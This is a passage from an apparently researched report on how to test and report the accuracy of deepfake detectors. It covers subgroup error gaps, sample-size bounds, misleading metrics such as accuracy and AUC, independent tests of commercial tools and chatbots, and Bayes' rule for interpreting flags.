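The published result should identify the detector's version and the test date. Chandra and colleagues tested each vendor's latest version as of December 2024 without showing the vendors the test data, but contracts kept the researchers from revealing which vendor achieved which result. VendorBench-100 did not record which version of Alibaba's Qwen model it tested, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. A useful label would read, "Version 3.2, threshold 0.62, tested on 4 November 2026 on 3,000 real photographs and 2,000 fakes from 40 generators, 10 of them absent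 from training."

Each new version of a detector should be tested again, preferably on items its developers have not seen. Each time they adjust the detector after looking at its errors, they are in effect training on the test set, and later results on that set become less informative. They should also count the files the detector failed to process, which Chandra and colleagues left out of each detector's score.

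### Report errors by subgroup: the detection equity gap

A detector with a low overall error rate can still hardly work for some groups of people. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups with forensic experts when they have a suspicious recording. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on the force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with the fact-checkers and experts involved. It describes a "detection equity gap" between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are in the places that need them most, especially in poorer countries.

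Their cases point to the groups a developer should count separately. Poor video quality caused the tools to fail on a clip that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Loud music obscured the evidence in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. A tool could not process the local language of a conversation recorded in Sudan, and models failed on a walkie-talkie recording from the civil war there because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the audio in their training data. Darker skin and heavy compression hindered detection in a video of a Ghanaian politician. Experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces, which made the detectors more likely to raise false alarms on content showing other people.

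The TRIED Benchmark is a checklist for developers and policymakers. It has six parts:

- how the tool copes with real-world material
- how clearly it explains its results and limits
- whether the intended users can afford and operate it
- fairness in its data and testing
- how its maker will update it, and withdraw it when updates stop
- how it fits with other ways of verifying an item

Unlike a test set, it produces no error rates. The cases behind it reached WITNESS because they were difficult or contested, so they can't show how often a detector fails on a typical upload. It is useful because it tells a developer what to measure and includes requirements that ordinary benchmarks leave out. One good requirement is that makers remove an unmaintained detector from public access, since an abandoned website will keep giving verdicts on content from generators that were not in its training data.

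Chandra and colleagues measured several of these weaknesses. Their retrained audio detectors were 7.21% less accurate on other languages than on English. Background music lowered accuracy by 17.94% and raised the miss rate by 26.12%, a concern because forgers often add music. They found no significant difference by skin colour in images, but the image detectors performed so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to see.

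A developer should publish both error rates, rather than accuracy, for each language, range of skin tones, type of phone and degree of compression, along with the number of items used to calculate each rate.

### How many items are enough

When a detector flags none of the real items in a test, a short calculation gives the kind of upper bound that PCAST reported for examiners. If the true rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of no false alarms among n real items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

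(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

| Real items, none flagged | False-alarm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a detector raises no false alarms on 15 real items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is 20% by the shortcut 3/n and 18% by the exact formula. Such a result on 15 family photographs therefore doesn't rule out a detector that wrongly flags one real photograph in six. Ruling out a false alarm rate of 1% takes about 300 real items with no false alarms.

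A sample of 300 items is a bare minimum. A detector whose actual false-alarm rate is 0.5% would produce no false alarms on 300 items only 22% of the time, and a single false alarm raises the requirement to about 475 items. A developer who wants to show a rate below 1% should collect a few thousand.

A detector that flags 8 of 100 real items could plausibly have an actual false-alarm rate of about 4% to 15%. With 80 of 1,000, the range is about 6.5% to 9.8%, and with 800 of 10,000 it is 7.5% to 8.5%.

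The formulas assume independent items. Three hundred frames from one video, or 300 copies of one photograph at different compression levels, are much closer to one independent item than to 300, so the developer should count original videos and photographs.

The sample-size calculation applies separately to every subgroup, so showing a false positive rate below 1% in each of ten languages takes at least 3,000 real recordings. Even if twenty groups all had the same true rate, about one of them would fall outside its 95% range by chance. A group that looks bad needs a second test before anyone draws a conclusion, as does a group that looks fine on only 15 items.

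The rule also applies to misses. A detector that catches all ten videos that Roca and colleagues supply from one generator could still miss up to 26% of that generator's output.

### Why the usual summary figures mislead

Like accuracy, some other popular figures merge the two kinds of error. VendorBench-100, dated 30 July 2026, contains some extreme examples of how such figures mislead. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial services, seven general-purpose chatbots and 24 open-source detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real images, using an estimated probability of 0.5 as the threshold for all of them.

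**Accuracy.** In a test of 79 fakes and 21 real images, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, flagged 71 of the fakes and all the real images as fake, for an accuracy of 71%. The commercial service TruthScan flagged 28 fakes and no real images, for an accuracy of 49%. Calling every image fake would have scored 79%. If the test had contained 21 fakes and 79 real images, GLM-5.2's accuracy would have been about 19% at the same error rates.

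**F1** is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. It ignores real items that the detector correctly leaves alone, so it too gives high scores for indiscriminate flagging when most test items are fake. GLM-5.2 scored 0.83 out of 1, less than the 0.88 it would have scored by calling everything fake.

The example detector, which flags 70% of fakes and 8% of real items, shows how far both figures depend on the mix:

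| Share of fakes in the test | Example detector: accuracy | Example detector: F1 | Calling everything fake: accuracy | Calling everything fake: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.8% | 0.58 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 81.0% | 0.79 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 79% | 74.6% | 0.81 | 79% | 0.88 |

The detector is the same in every row. On a test with VendorBench's mix, it ranks below a rule that ignores the picture on both figures.

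The **area under the curve (AUC)** is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers like AUC because it does not depend on a threshold or on the mix of fake and real items, but users see only verdicts at one threshold. TruthScan and Hive, another commercial service, had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.90, yet caught only 35% and 30% of the fakes at the threshold Deshmukh and colleagues used.

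AUC also averages over thresholds that no public tool could use. Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90 can therefore perform very differently at a threshold that flags 1% of real items. If one scores 80% of fakes above every real item and the rest as if they were real, it catches about 80% of fakes. If the other scores all fakes within the range of the highest-scoring fifth of real items, spread evenly among them, it catches 5%.

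Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC halves from nearly 1 is doing little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues found that the AUC of open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower on their collection than on the academic tests on which the detectors had done well. NIST cites a drop of the same size as "performance degradation", which might be misread to mean that detectors keep half their ability in the field.

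Researchers who study voice fakes often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 real recordings at that threshold, which is too many for most public uses. The equal error rate doesn't show how many fakes the detector would still catch if its maker raised the threshold enough to flag only 50 of those recordings.

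Deshmukh and colleagues ranked their detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes and is zero for a rule that calls everything fake. GLM-5.2 rightly ranked near the bottom. But the coefficient still combines the two kinds of error into one number and changes with the share of fakes. For the example detector, it falls from 0.64 when half the items are fake to 0.53 when a tenth are.

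The most useful headline figure for a public detector is its detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as "catches 60% of fakes while flagging 1% of real photographs". This figure keeps the two errors separate, doesn't depend on the mix of real and fake items, and describes a setting the tool can use. To obtain it, the developer chooses a false-alarm rate, finds the threshold that produces it on one set of real items, and then measures both error rates at that threshold on a fresh set, because a threshold will look slightly too good on the items used to choose it. The sample must also be large enough to measure the chosen rate. With 300 real items, a 1% threshold depends on the three highest-scoring photographs, and one odd picture can shift it.

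VendorBench-100 is too small to measure a low false-alarm rate, since one false alarm among its 21 real images is already 4.8%. Its size also weakens the claim by Deshmukh and colleagues that Neural Defend and Reality Defender were the only tools an organisation could plausibly trust without human review. Those two flagged 3 and 2 of the real images, which is compatible with false-alarm rates of up to 33% and 27%. Five other tools that caught at least some fakes flagged no real images, but that is still compatible with a rate of up to 13%. The paper gives no confidence intervals and describes the set as a stress test that cannot estimate accuracy in the field.

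The product ranking's six authors all list a university or college in Portugal or India as their employer, and none lists a detector company. They include no statement about funding or competing interests, which readers would want because one vendor won by a wide margin. They published their code, but the data page by Deshmukh and Deshmukh (2026), *VendorBench-100*, limits the images to approved applicants doing non-commercial work.

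### What official programmes test

Governments have begun to run their own tests, but the public ones so far offer little help in choosing a detector. On 5 February 2026, the UK government announced what it called a world-first evaluation framework (*Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*). Two weeks later, it named the partners, including the Home Office, the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute (*Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*). They are testing tools against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and the results are meant to set standards for industry. The government also paid for a four-day challenge, hosted by Microsoft, in which more than 350 participants sorted real, fake and partly manipulated media.

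Neither announcement mentions false alarms or how many real items the tests contain, and no results seem to have appeared yet. Mortimer reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (1 December 2026) that the government had declined to ban such deepfakes because there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something.

In the United States, NIST's testing is furthest along for text. In a pilot, it scored text detectors by AUC and by the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual outcomes (NIST, 2025). NIST scheduled new text and image-watermark challenges for October 2026 but listed its next image challenge only as "Coming Soon". A separate NIST forensic project builds difficult test images from faces of people who do not exist, which avoids using anyone's likeness, and alters them with techniques meant to fool detectors. NIST also plans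 guidelines to train forensic examiners to validate detection software themselves, on scenarios like those in their own cases. The Department of Homeland Security tests a narrower product, remote identity checks, and extended those tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026).

The Microsoft, Northwestern and WITNESS benchmark is available, and Microsoft dates its latest update to spring 2026. Its makers forbid training on it but admit that they cannot stop detector companies from doing so. They therefore advise buyers not to judge commercial products by it. A newsroom or election office that wants to compare products needs a collection that no vendor has seen, with several hundred real items from its own inbox.

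## How often the detectors people use are wrong

The official test programmes have not yet published results, so the evidence on public detectors comes from researchers, journalists and one vendor. Because their tests contain few real items, they measure misses much better than false alarms. Most testers do not report confidence intervals, but their published figures are enough to calculate them, and many are very wide.

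### Free image tools

In a study published in March 2026, Rettinger and colleagues tested six free tools on 250 images. Investigators with law-enforcement experience used three forensic viewers to judge 100 images (63 fake, 37 real) and ran three classifiers on a separate set of 150 (90 fake, 60 real). Before anyone ran the classifiers, one investigator judged the same 150 images by eye, using only zoom. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

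| Tool | Fakes caught | 95% range | Real images wrongly flagged | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InVID & WeVerify (viewer) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 77–93% | 23 of 37 (62%) | 46–76% |
| FotoForensics (viewer) | 53 of 63 (84%) | 73–91% | 16 of 37 (43%) | 29–59% |
| Forensically (viewer) | 52 of 63 (83%) | 71–90% | 11 of 37 (30%) | 17–46% |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 60–78% | 5 of 60 (8%) | 4–18% |
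| BitMind (classifier) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 42–62% | 5 of 60 (8%) | 4–18% |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 43 of 90 (48%) | 38–58% | 4 of 60 (7%) | 3–16% |
| Investigator, by eye | 85 of 90 (94%) | 88–98% | 4 of 60 (7%) | 3–16% |

The paper's text puts InVID & WeVerify's detection rate at 83%, but only the 87% in its results table fits the plugin's overall accuracy.

With the InVID plugin, the investigator passed 14 of the 37 real images (38%) and flagged the other 62%, along with 87% of the fakes, so the plugin did little to separate real images from fakes. The viewers highlight anything that disturbs an image's compression or noise, and ordinary photographs contain many such disturbances. In one genuine photograph, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background set off several of InVID's checks at once. In another, Forensically's clone detection, which searches for copied patches,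 marked the repeating texture of a building.

Whether some of these flags are false alarms depends on what counts as real. The 37 real images included edited photographs, and the study counted a flag on one of these as an error because the picture was neither a deepfake nor a forgery. But a viewer that reveals an edit is working correctly, and a journalist checking a photograph for retouching might not consider the flag an error.

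The classifiers, by contrast, missed fakes more often than they flagged real images. FaceOnLive caught 70% of fakes and wrongly flagged 8% of real images, the same rates as the example detector. The other two wrongly flagged about as many real images but caught only about half the fakes. The real images came from research collections such as CelebA and FFHQ, portrait sets that AI developers have used for years. The classifiers may have been trained on some of these images, in which case their false-alarm rates would be higher on pictures from people's phones.

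How often the classifiers missed fakes depended heavily on the generator. All three labeled all ten images from HeyGen, a company that sells AI avatars, as real. Because the test included only ten of these, the true detection rate for HeyGen images could be as high as 26%, which would still be poor. Of the faces from two older generators, DecopyAI caught all ten from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. FaceOnLive caught all 20 diffusion-made images of crime scenes.

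The investigator was right about 141 of the 150 images, or 94%, with a range of 89% to 97%. Misshapen eyes, mouths and teeth were the most common clues to fakes that the classifiers had missed. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, only slightly more often than the investigator alone. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time. These figures describe one trained person and do not show how well other investigators would do, let alone members of the public. The paper concludes that human evaluators significantly outperform all the tools, although the viewers' results came from a different set of images. The abstract of the conference version by Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) is more careful, comparing the investigator only with the classifiers and calling the tools useful for early triage but not as standalone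 evidence.

### BitMind's reply

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026), Miyachi and Uys, who both work for BitMind, evaluated the company's own detector on 19 public datasets. They acknowledge that Rettinger and colleagues found low detection rates, so they report how many fakes the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Their most relevant results come from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection by Chandra and colleagues. The accuracy figures for images imply that, at the default threshold of 0.5, BitMind caught about 82% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 8% of real images. That false-alarm rate matches the 5 of 60 in the independent test, but the detection rate is much higher than the 52% in that test. At a threshold that flags 1% of real images, BitMind caught 58% of fakes.

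The video detector did worse. It caught 224 of 385 fake videos (58%) at the default threshold and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 real ones (14%). At a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 24% of the fakes. Miyachi and Uys describe this as an open weakness. The 24% is imprecise because that threshold depends on only about four of the 429 real videos.

On GenImage, a large academic collection, the image detector caught 99.9% of fakes at the same 1% false-alarm rate. A vendor that published only this result would have misled readers about how well the detector works on social media.

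BitMind caught 58% of fake images while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. The best commercial image detector in the original Deepfake-Eval-2024 test, an anonymous product that Chandra and colleagues tested in December 2024, caught 71%, and its other published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of real images. Miyachi and Uys claim that BitMind matches this detector because the two have similar AUCs (0.915 for BitMind and 0.90 for the other), but BitMind caught far fewer fakes at a similar false-alarm rate.

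BitMind also has trouble with pictures that AI has only partly altered. On the AI-GenBench collection, it caught between 41% and 53% of images from four tools at its default threshold. Most of these tools fill in a missing or erased area. BitMind still ranked almost all these images as more likely to be fake than the real ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

Updates may explain part of the gap between BitMind's results and those of the independent study by Rettinger and colleagues. Miyachi and Uys tested the version of 15 April 2026, which came out after that study. On a fixed set of images from recent generators, BitMind's AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April one. Later versions had trained on output from those generators, though not on the test images, so the rise shows how fast BitMind catches up with known generators but doesn't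 measure how well it detects images from unknown ones.

BitMind has published its testing code, and the interface for paying customers ran the tested version of the model when the paper came out. Outsiders can check the results as long as the company keeps that version in service. The model remains private, and the figures for rival products come from other papers, not new tests.

### Commercial image detectors on political pictures and war photographs

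In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools on political images that people had shared on social media, mostly in the United States. The real images included some that people had wrongly called deepfakes. The paper describes 214 fake and 18 real images, but its results are consistent with 200 fake and 32 real ones. For example, a chatbot that called every image fake scored 86.2%, which is 200 of 232.

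The paper's "false acceptance rate", which is a miss rate, also reveals how many real images each tool flagged once it is combined with the tool's accuracy. The figures for six of the nine tools fit whole numbers of images:

| Tool | Fakes missed | Real images wrongly flagged | 95% range for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 11 of 199 (5.5%) | 4 of 32 | 5–28% |
| AI or Not | 24 of 200 (12%) | 1 of 32 | 1–16% |
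| Is It AI | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0 of 31 | 0–9% |
| Hive | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | 1 of 32 | 1–16% |
| Winston | 87 of 200 (43.5%) | 2 of 32 | 2–20% |
| Deepfake Detector | 117 of 200 (58.5%) | 0 of 32 | 0–9% |

Each detector was tested on about 200 fakes, enough to show clearly that their miss rates differ. Most of the differences in their false-alarm rates could be due to chance. Reality Defender, for example, could easily have raised four false alarms to Deepfake Detector's none by chance.

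Only four of the nine tools were more accurate than labeling every image fake. One of the four, Incode, is an identity-verification product that rejects pictures without a large enough face, so its score covers only some of the images.

Some misses also come from a broad definition of "fake". Lin and colleagues told their labellers to count Photoshop composites, memes and cartoons as fake, whether or not AI had made them, so a detector that correctly found no AI in a hand-made composite was counted as missing a fake.

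Open-source detectors from universities did worse than the best commercial tools. According to the paper, F3Net was the only academic or government detector to beat the always-fake rule on images and videos combined. But the always-fake rule would have done better on the items F3Net scored. F3Net's rates imply that it wrongly flagged all 15 real images and 25 of the 28 real videos among them.

For NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war through five detectors in late April and early May 2026, using the free or cheapest version of each. The images came from Reuters, the Associated Press, newspapers and Google Earth. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered copies of each image. The light version had improved lighting and a blurred background, while the heavy version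 changed the image's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. A score of 50% or more counted as a flag.

| Tool | Genuine images wrongly flagged | 95% range | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20–64% | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1–30% | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
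| Hive | 0 of 15 | 0–18% | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 0–18% | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

NewsGuard reports Hive's result on heavy edits as both nine of 15 and 73.33%, but 73.33% would be 11 of 15. For the tools that raised no false alarms, the range comes from the sample-size rule for zero errors.

Together, the five tools were wrong in 10 of 75 verdicts on genuine images, or 13.3%. This is an average across tools that made from zero to six errors each, so it is not the false-alarm rate of any particular detector. The 75 verdicts are also not independent, because all five tools judged the same 15 images.

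The test is large enough to show that ScamAI raises more false alarms on such images than Hive. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, a gap of six to none would occur only about 2 times in 100. A gap of three to none, as between ZeroGPT and Hive, would occur about 22 times in 100, so the test can't show which of those two is better. Hive raised no false alarms on these 15 images, but it has raised them elsewhere. It rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

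Two of the companies whose detectors gave false alarms blamed image quality. ScamAI's co-founder said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real picture. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing, compression, high contrast and blur can all cause false alarms, and that pictures from war zones often have several of these features.

### Video and sound

The commercial video tools that Lin and colleagues tested failed in different ways. Hive missed about two-thirds of the fakes but flagged few real videos. AI or Not missed only 24 of the 141 fakes but flagged 19 of the 32 real videos (59%, with a range of 42% to 74%). The same company's image detector flagged only 1 of 32 real pictures, so a vendor's good results on images are weak evidence that its video tool is accurate.

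Two detectors from a US defence research programme missed nearly all the fake videos. Their makers had built them to detect images from generative adversarial networks, an older technique, and had stopped updating them some time before the test.

In December 2024, the best commercial video model tested by Chandra and colleagues caught 77% of fakes and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 21% of real videos. The best audio model caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 7% of real recordings. These were the best of six video models and eight audio models, so a typical product was worse. All the test videos had photorealistic faces, and open-source video models were on average 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces than on others.

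The audio figures need more caution because the labellers partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. Open-source audio models, before retraining, did far worse than the commercial ones. One, P3, flagged every recording, real or fake. After retraining on part of the collection, it wrongly flagged 12% of real clips and missed 18% of fakes.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026. Seven of them could check audio. Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, recognising AI voices and music with high confidence even after the reporters had heavily altered the sound. All seven correctly classified a recording of a reporter reading an AI-written text as a real voice. The version reprinted in Malaysia's The Star gives no error rates, so the test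 shows that some audio detectors can work well but not how often they fail.

The newspaper's reporters found that the tools were better at recognising real pictures than fake ones. Few could analyse video, and those that could did well on real videos from phones and news sites but had mixed results on fakes. Many detectors caught an AI picture of two people laughing but struggled with one of an invented seaside port, perhaps because some had been trained mainly on faces. Most failed to flag real photographs altered with AI, including one of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

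### Chatbots

General-purpose chatbots can miss fakes or raise false alarms, but most tests measure only one of these errors. The Tow Center's test in Columbia Journalism Review used ten real press photographs, so it could measure only false alarms. All seven chatbots called at least one photograph AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high called six AI-generated, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate from 31% to 83%. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a rate from 2% to 40%.

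Some of the errors came from how the chatbots searched. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because its search failed to find the picture in reputable news outlets. The chatbots were also inconsistent, sometimes calling a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse.

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked AI tools to make false election images, video and audio, then asked chatbots whether the results were authentic. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) that most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. New York Times reporters had also seen ChatGPT fail to recognise a picture it had created moments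 earlier.

A chatbot does not remember the images it made in other conversations, so it must either find a label in the file or judge the picture by its appearance. California's AI Transparency Act now requires large AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. When the Brennan Center repeated its test after the law took effect, most chatbots still failed because they did not check for the labels (Ahmed 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). This is easier to fix than a weak classifier because the company only has to connect the chatbot to a label reader, though label readers also fail sometimes. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots also repeated false claims about fake content after its fact-checkers had published corrections, so a chatbot with access to a good fact-check may still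 not use it.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real and fake images and videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13 of 200 fake images but appears to have wrongly flagged 13 of the 32 real ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 28 fakes and flagged 1 real image. Both sometimes failed to answer in the required format, and how the study handled those failures may have affected the counts. On video, GPT-5 missed 52 of 141 fakes, Claude 39 and Gemini 35, and they wrongly flagged about 2, 6 and 10 of the 32 real videos, respectively. In this small group, the chatbots that caught more fake videos also flagged more real ones, so they may differ more in how readily they label something fake than in how well they tell real from fake.

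### Why the results disagree

Hive's detection rate varied widely between tests. It caught 163 of 200 fake political images (81.5%) in September 2025, 9 or 11 of NewsGuard's 15 heavily altered photographs in spring 2026, and 30% of the fakes in VendorBench-100, the July 2026 ranking. It rarely flagged real images as fake, with 1 false alarm in 32 political images and none in NewsGuard's 15.

The choice of fakes probably explains most of the difference between the three detection rates. The political images came from social media and dated mostly from 2023 and 2024, so Hive had time to train on similar ones. NewsGuard's heavy edits changed one part of a real photograph and kept much of the rest, which leaves a classifier less to detect. VendorBench-100 consists of images chosen to be difficult. Hive has no single true detection rate, because the rate depends on the mixture of fakes being tested.

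The real items vary just as much. Rettinger and colleagues used portraits from research collections, NewsGuard used news photographs and satellite images, and Lin and colleagues used pictures and videos that had caused a political dispute. A photograph that someone has already called fake is likely to look odd, so tests that use such pictures should produce more false alarms than tests that use ordinary ones. Ordinary users' uploads probably fall somewhere between research portraits and disputed war photographs.

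Another cause is that products differ in their thresholds and in what they count as AI. Sightengine's founder said that its base model aims to flag only images that AI has generated or heavily edited, while ScamAI's co-founder said that its model will flag a real photograph if it detects an AI filter. The effect is clearest in NewsGuard's lightly edited pictures. If they count as real, AI or Not's false-alarm rate rises from 1 in 15 to 14 in 30 and Hive's from none to 4 in 30. If they count as fake, Hive and Sightengine each missed 11 of 15. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok may also redraw a whole picture when asked to improve its lighting, so calling the result AI-generated is not clearly wrong. The industry has no standard for classifying such images, and at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images.

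Tests by The New York Times and NewsGuard both found more misses than false alarms, although their headlines seem to conflict. The Times reported that detectors handled real images better than fake ones. NewsGuard's title stressed that detectors often call authentic content fake, the error it considered more damaging, but the tools it tested missed 18 or 20 of 75 heavy edits and flagged 10 genuine images.

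Finally, the tests were run at different times, and many of the products they covered have since changed or been replaced. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 and o4-mini-high, Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google has replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were two years old by December 2026, and several companies told The New York Times early in 2026 that they were about to release major updates. The Brennan Center's more recent test, from October, shows that newer chatbots still miss fakes, but it included no real images. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers the official detection tools of thirteen AI companies as of August 2026, but those tools mostly look for the companies' own marks.

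The results for the forensic viewers will probably stay valid longest. FotoForensics relies mainly on error level analysis, which does not depend on training data. Its detection rate may fall as generators improve, but real photographs with strong contrast or repeated compression will keep producing the same misleading traces.

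## Why a flag can be wrong more often than right

The example detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 8% of real items, the same rates as one free image classifier. The share of its flags that are correct (the predictive value) depends on the share of items that are fake (the base rate). When fakes are rare, there are so many real items that 8% of them can outnumber the fakes the detector catches.

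### Counting the flags

Among 1,000 items of which 100 are fake, the detector flags 70 fakes and 72 real items, so 49% of its flags are right.

If 500 of the 1,000 items are fake, the detector flags 350 fakes and 40 real items, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 are fake, it flags 7 fakes and 79 real items, so 8% of its flags are right. The table gives average counts for these and other mixes.

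| Fakes among 1,000 items | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 80 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 7 | 79 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 35 | 76 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 70 | 72 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 250 | 175 | 60 | 74% | 10% |
| 500 | 350 | 40 | 90% | 25% |
| 800 | 560 | 16 | 97% | 57% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of false alarms barely changes while the number of correct flags grows a hundredfold. The two numbers are equal when about 10.3% of the items are fake, and below that percentage most flags from this detector are wrong.

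Google reports that its own tools handle a million items a day. At that volume and a base rate of 1%, a classifier with the example rates would produce about 79,000 false alarms and 7,000 correct flags a day.

The last column concerns a "no fake found" result. With 100 fakes among 1,000 items, an unflagged item is real 96.5% of the time, but 90% of the items were real before anyone checked them, so the result lowers the chance of a fake only from 10% to 3.5%. If half the items are fake, one unflagged item in four is fake, and if 80% are fake, an unflagged item is more likely fake than real. A "no fake found" result is therefore least reliable for doubtful items, which are the ones people most want to clear.

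### Bayes' rule

The same arithmetic works as a formula, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

chance that a flagged item is fake = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line is the share of all items that are both fake and flagged. The bottom line is the share of all items that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. For the example detector at a base rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.070 ÷ (0.070 + 0.072), or 49%. An unflagged item needs the complements of the two rates:

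chance that an unflagged item is fake = ((1 − d) × b) ÷ ((1 − d) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

At 10% this gives 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.828), or 3.5%.

When fakes are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves the predictive value far more than raising the detection rate does. At a base rate of 1%, if the example detector caught every fake, only 11% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 70% but flagged only 1% of real items, 41% would be correct. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, consider a stronger defence against impersonation on calls, which stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate conversations proceed. If 1% of conversations are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. The figure falls to 8.3% if 0.1% are attacks, and to 0.9% if 0.01% are. At the 0.1% base rate, cutting false alarms tenfold raises it from 8.3% to 47.4%.

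In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested Bayes' rule outside the deepfake field, using an event detector and an official index of which detected events were real. They ran the detector on three pools of candidates, and 81.7%, 9.0% and 0.0% of the items it accepted were not real. Based on its reliability in the last two pools, which were rich in true events, one would have expected 95.5% of its detections in the first pool to be right, but only 18.3% were. Bayes' rule, given each pool's base rate, came within 3.3% of the measured value every time.

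### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use in the head when odds replace percentages. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that an item is fake. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (d ÷ f)

A flag from the example detector multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.70 ÷ 0.08, or 8.75. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8.75 to 9, a 49% chance of a fake. Odds of 1 to 99 become 8.75 to 99, or 8%, and even odds become 8.75 to 1, or 90%. A "no fake found" result multiplies the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.92, which cuts them to about a third.

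In this form, the developer supplies the likelihood ratio, which can be measured on test items, and the user supplies the odds before the check, which depend on everything else known about the item. If a photograph comes from a news agency that names the photographer, a user might put the chance of a fake at 0.5%, and a flag would raise it to only about 4%. If a picture comes from an anonymous account and no other source shows the event, the user might start at 50%, and the same flag would raise the chance to 90%.

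Doctors reason this way about patients. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* describes a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy men, rates close to the example detector's. For an 80-year-old with an assumed 80% risk before the test, a positive result means about a 97% chance of cancer. For a 25-year-old with an assumed 0.5% risk, it means a chance of less than 5%. The article adds that a general practitioner and a cardiologist will interpret the same cardiac test differently because heart attacks are more common among the cardiologist's patients.

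Many users respond to a doubtful flag by trying a second detector. If the two tools make their errors independently, a second flag multiplies the odds by 8.75 again, and at a base rate of 10% the chance that the item is fake rises from 49% to 89%. If the same heavy compression causes errors in both tools, the second flag adds almost nothing. Jia and colleagues advise against treating tools that share training data as independent evidence. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines five scores, three of which come from versions of a single detector. Those three versions prepare the image in the same way, so they fail together.

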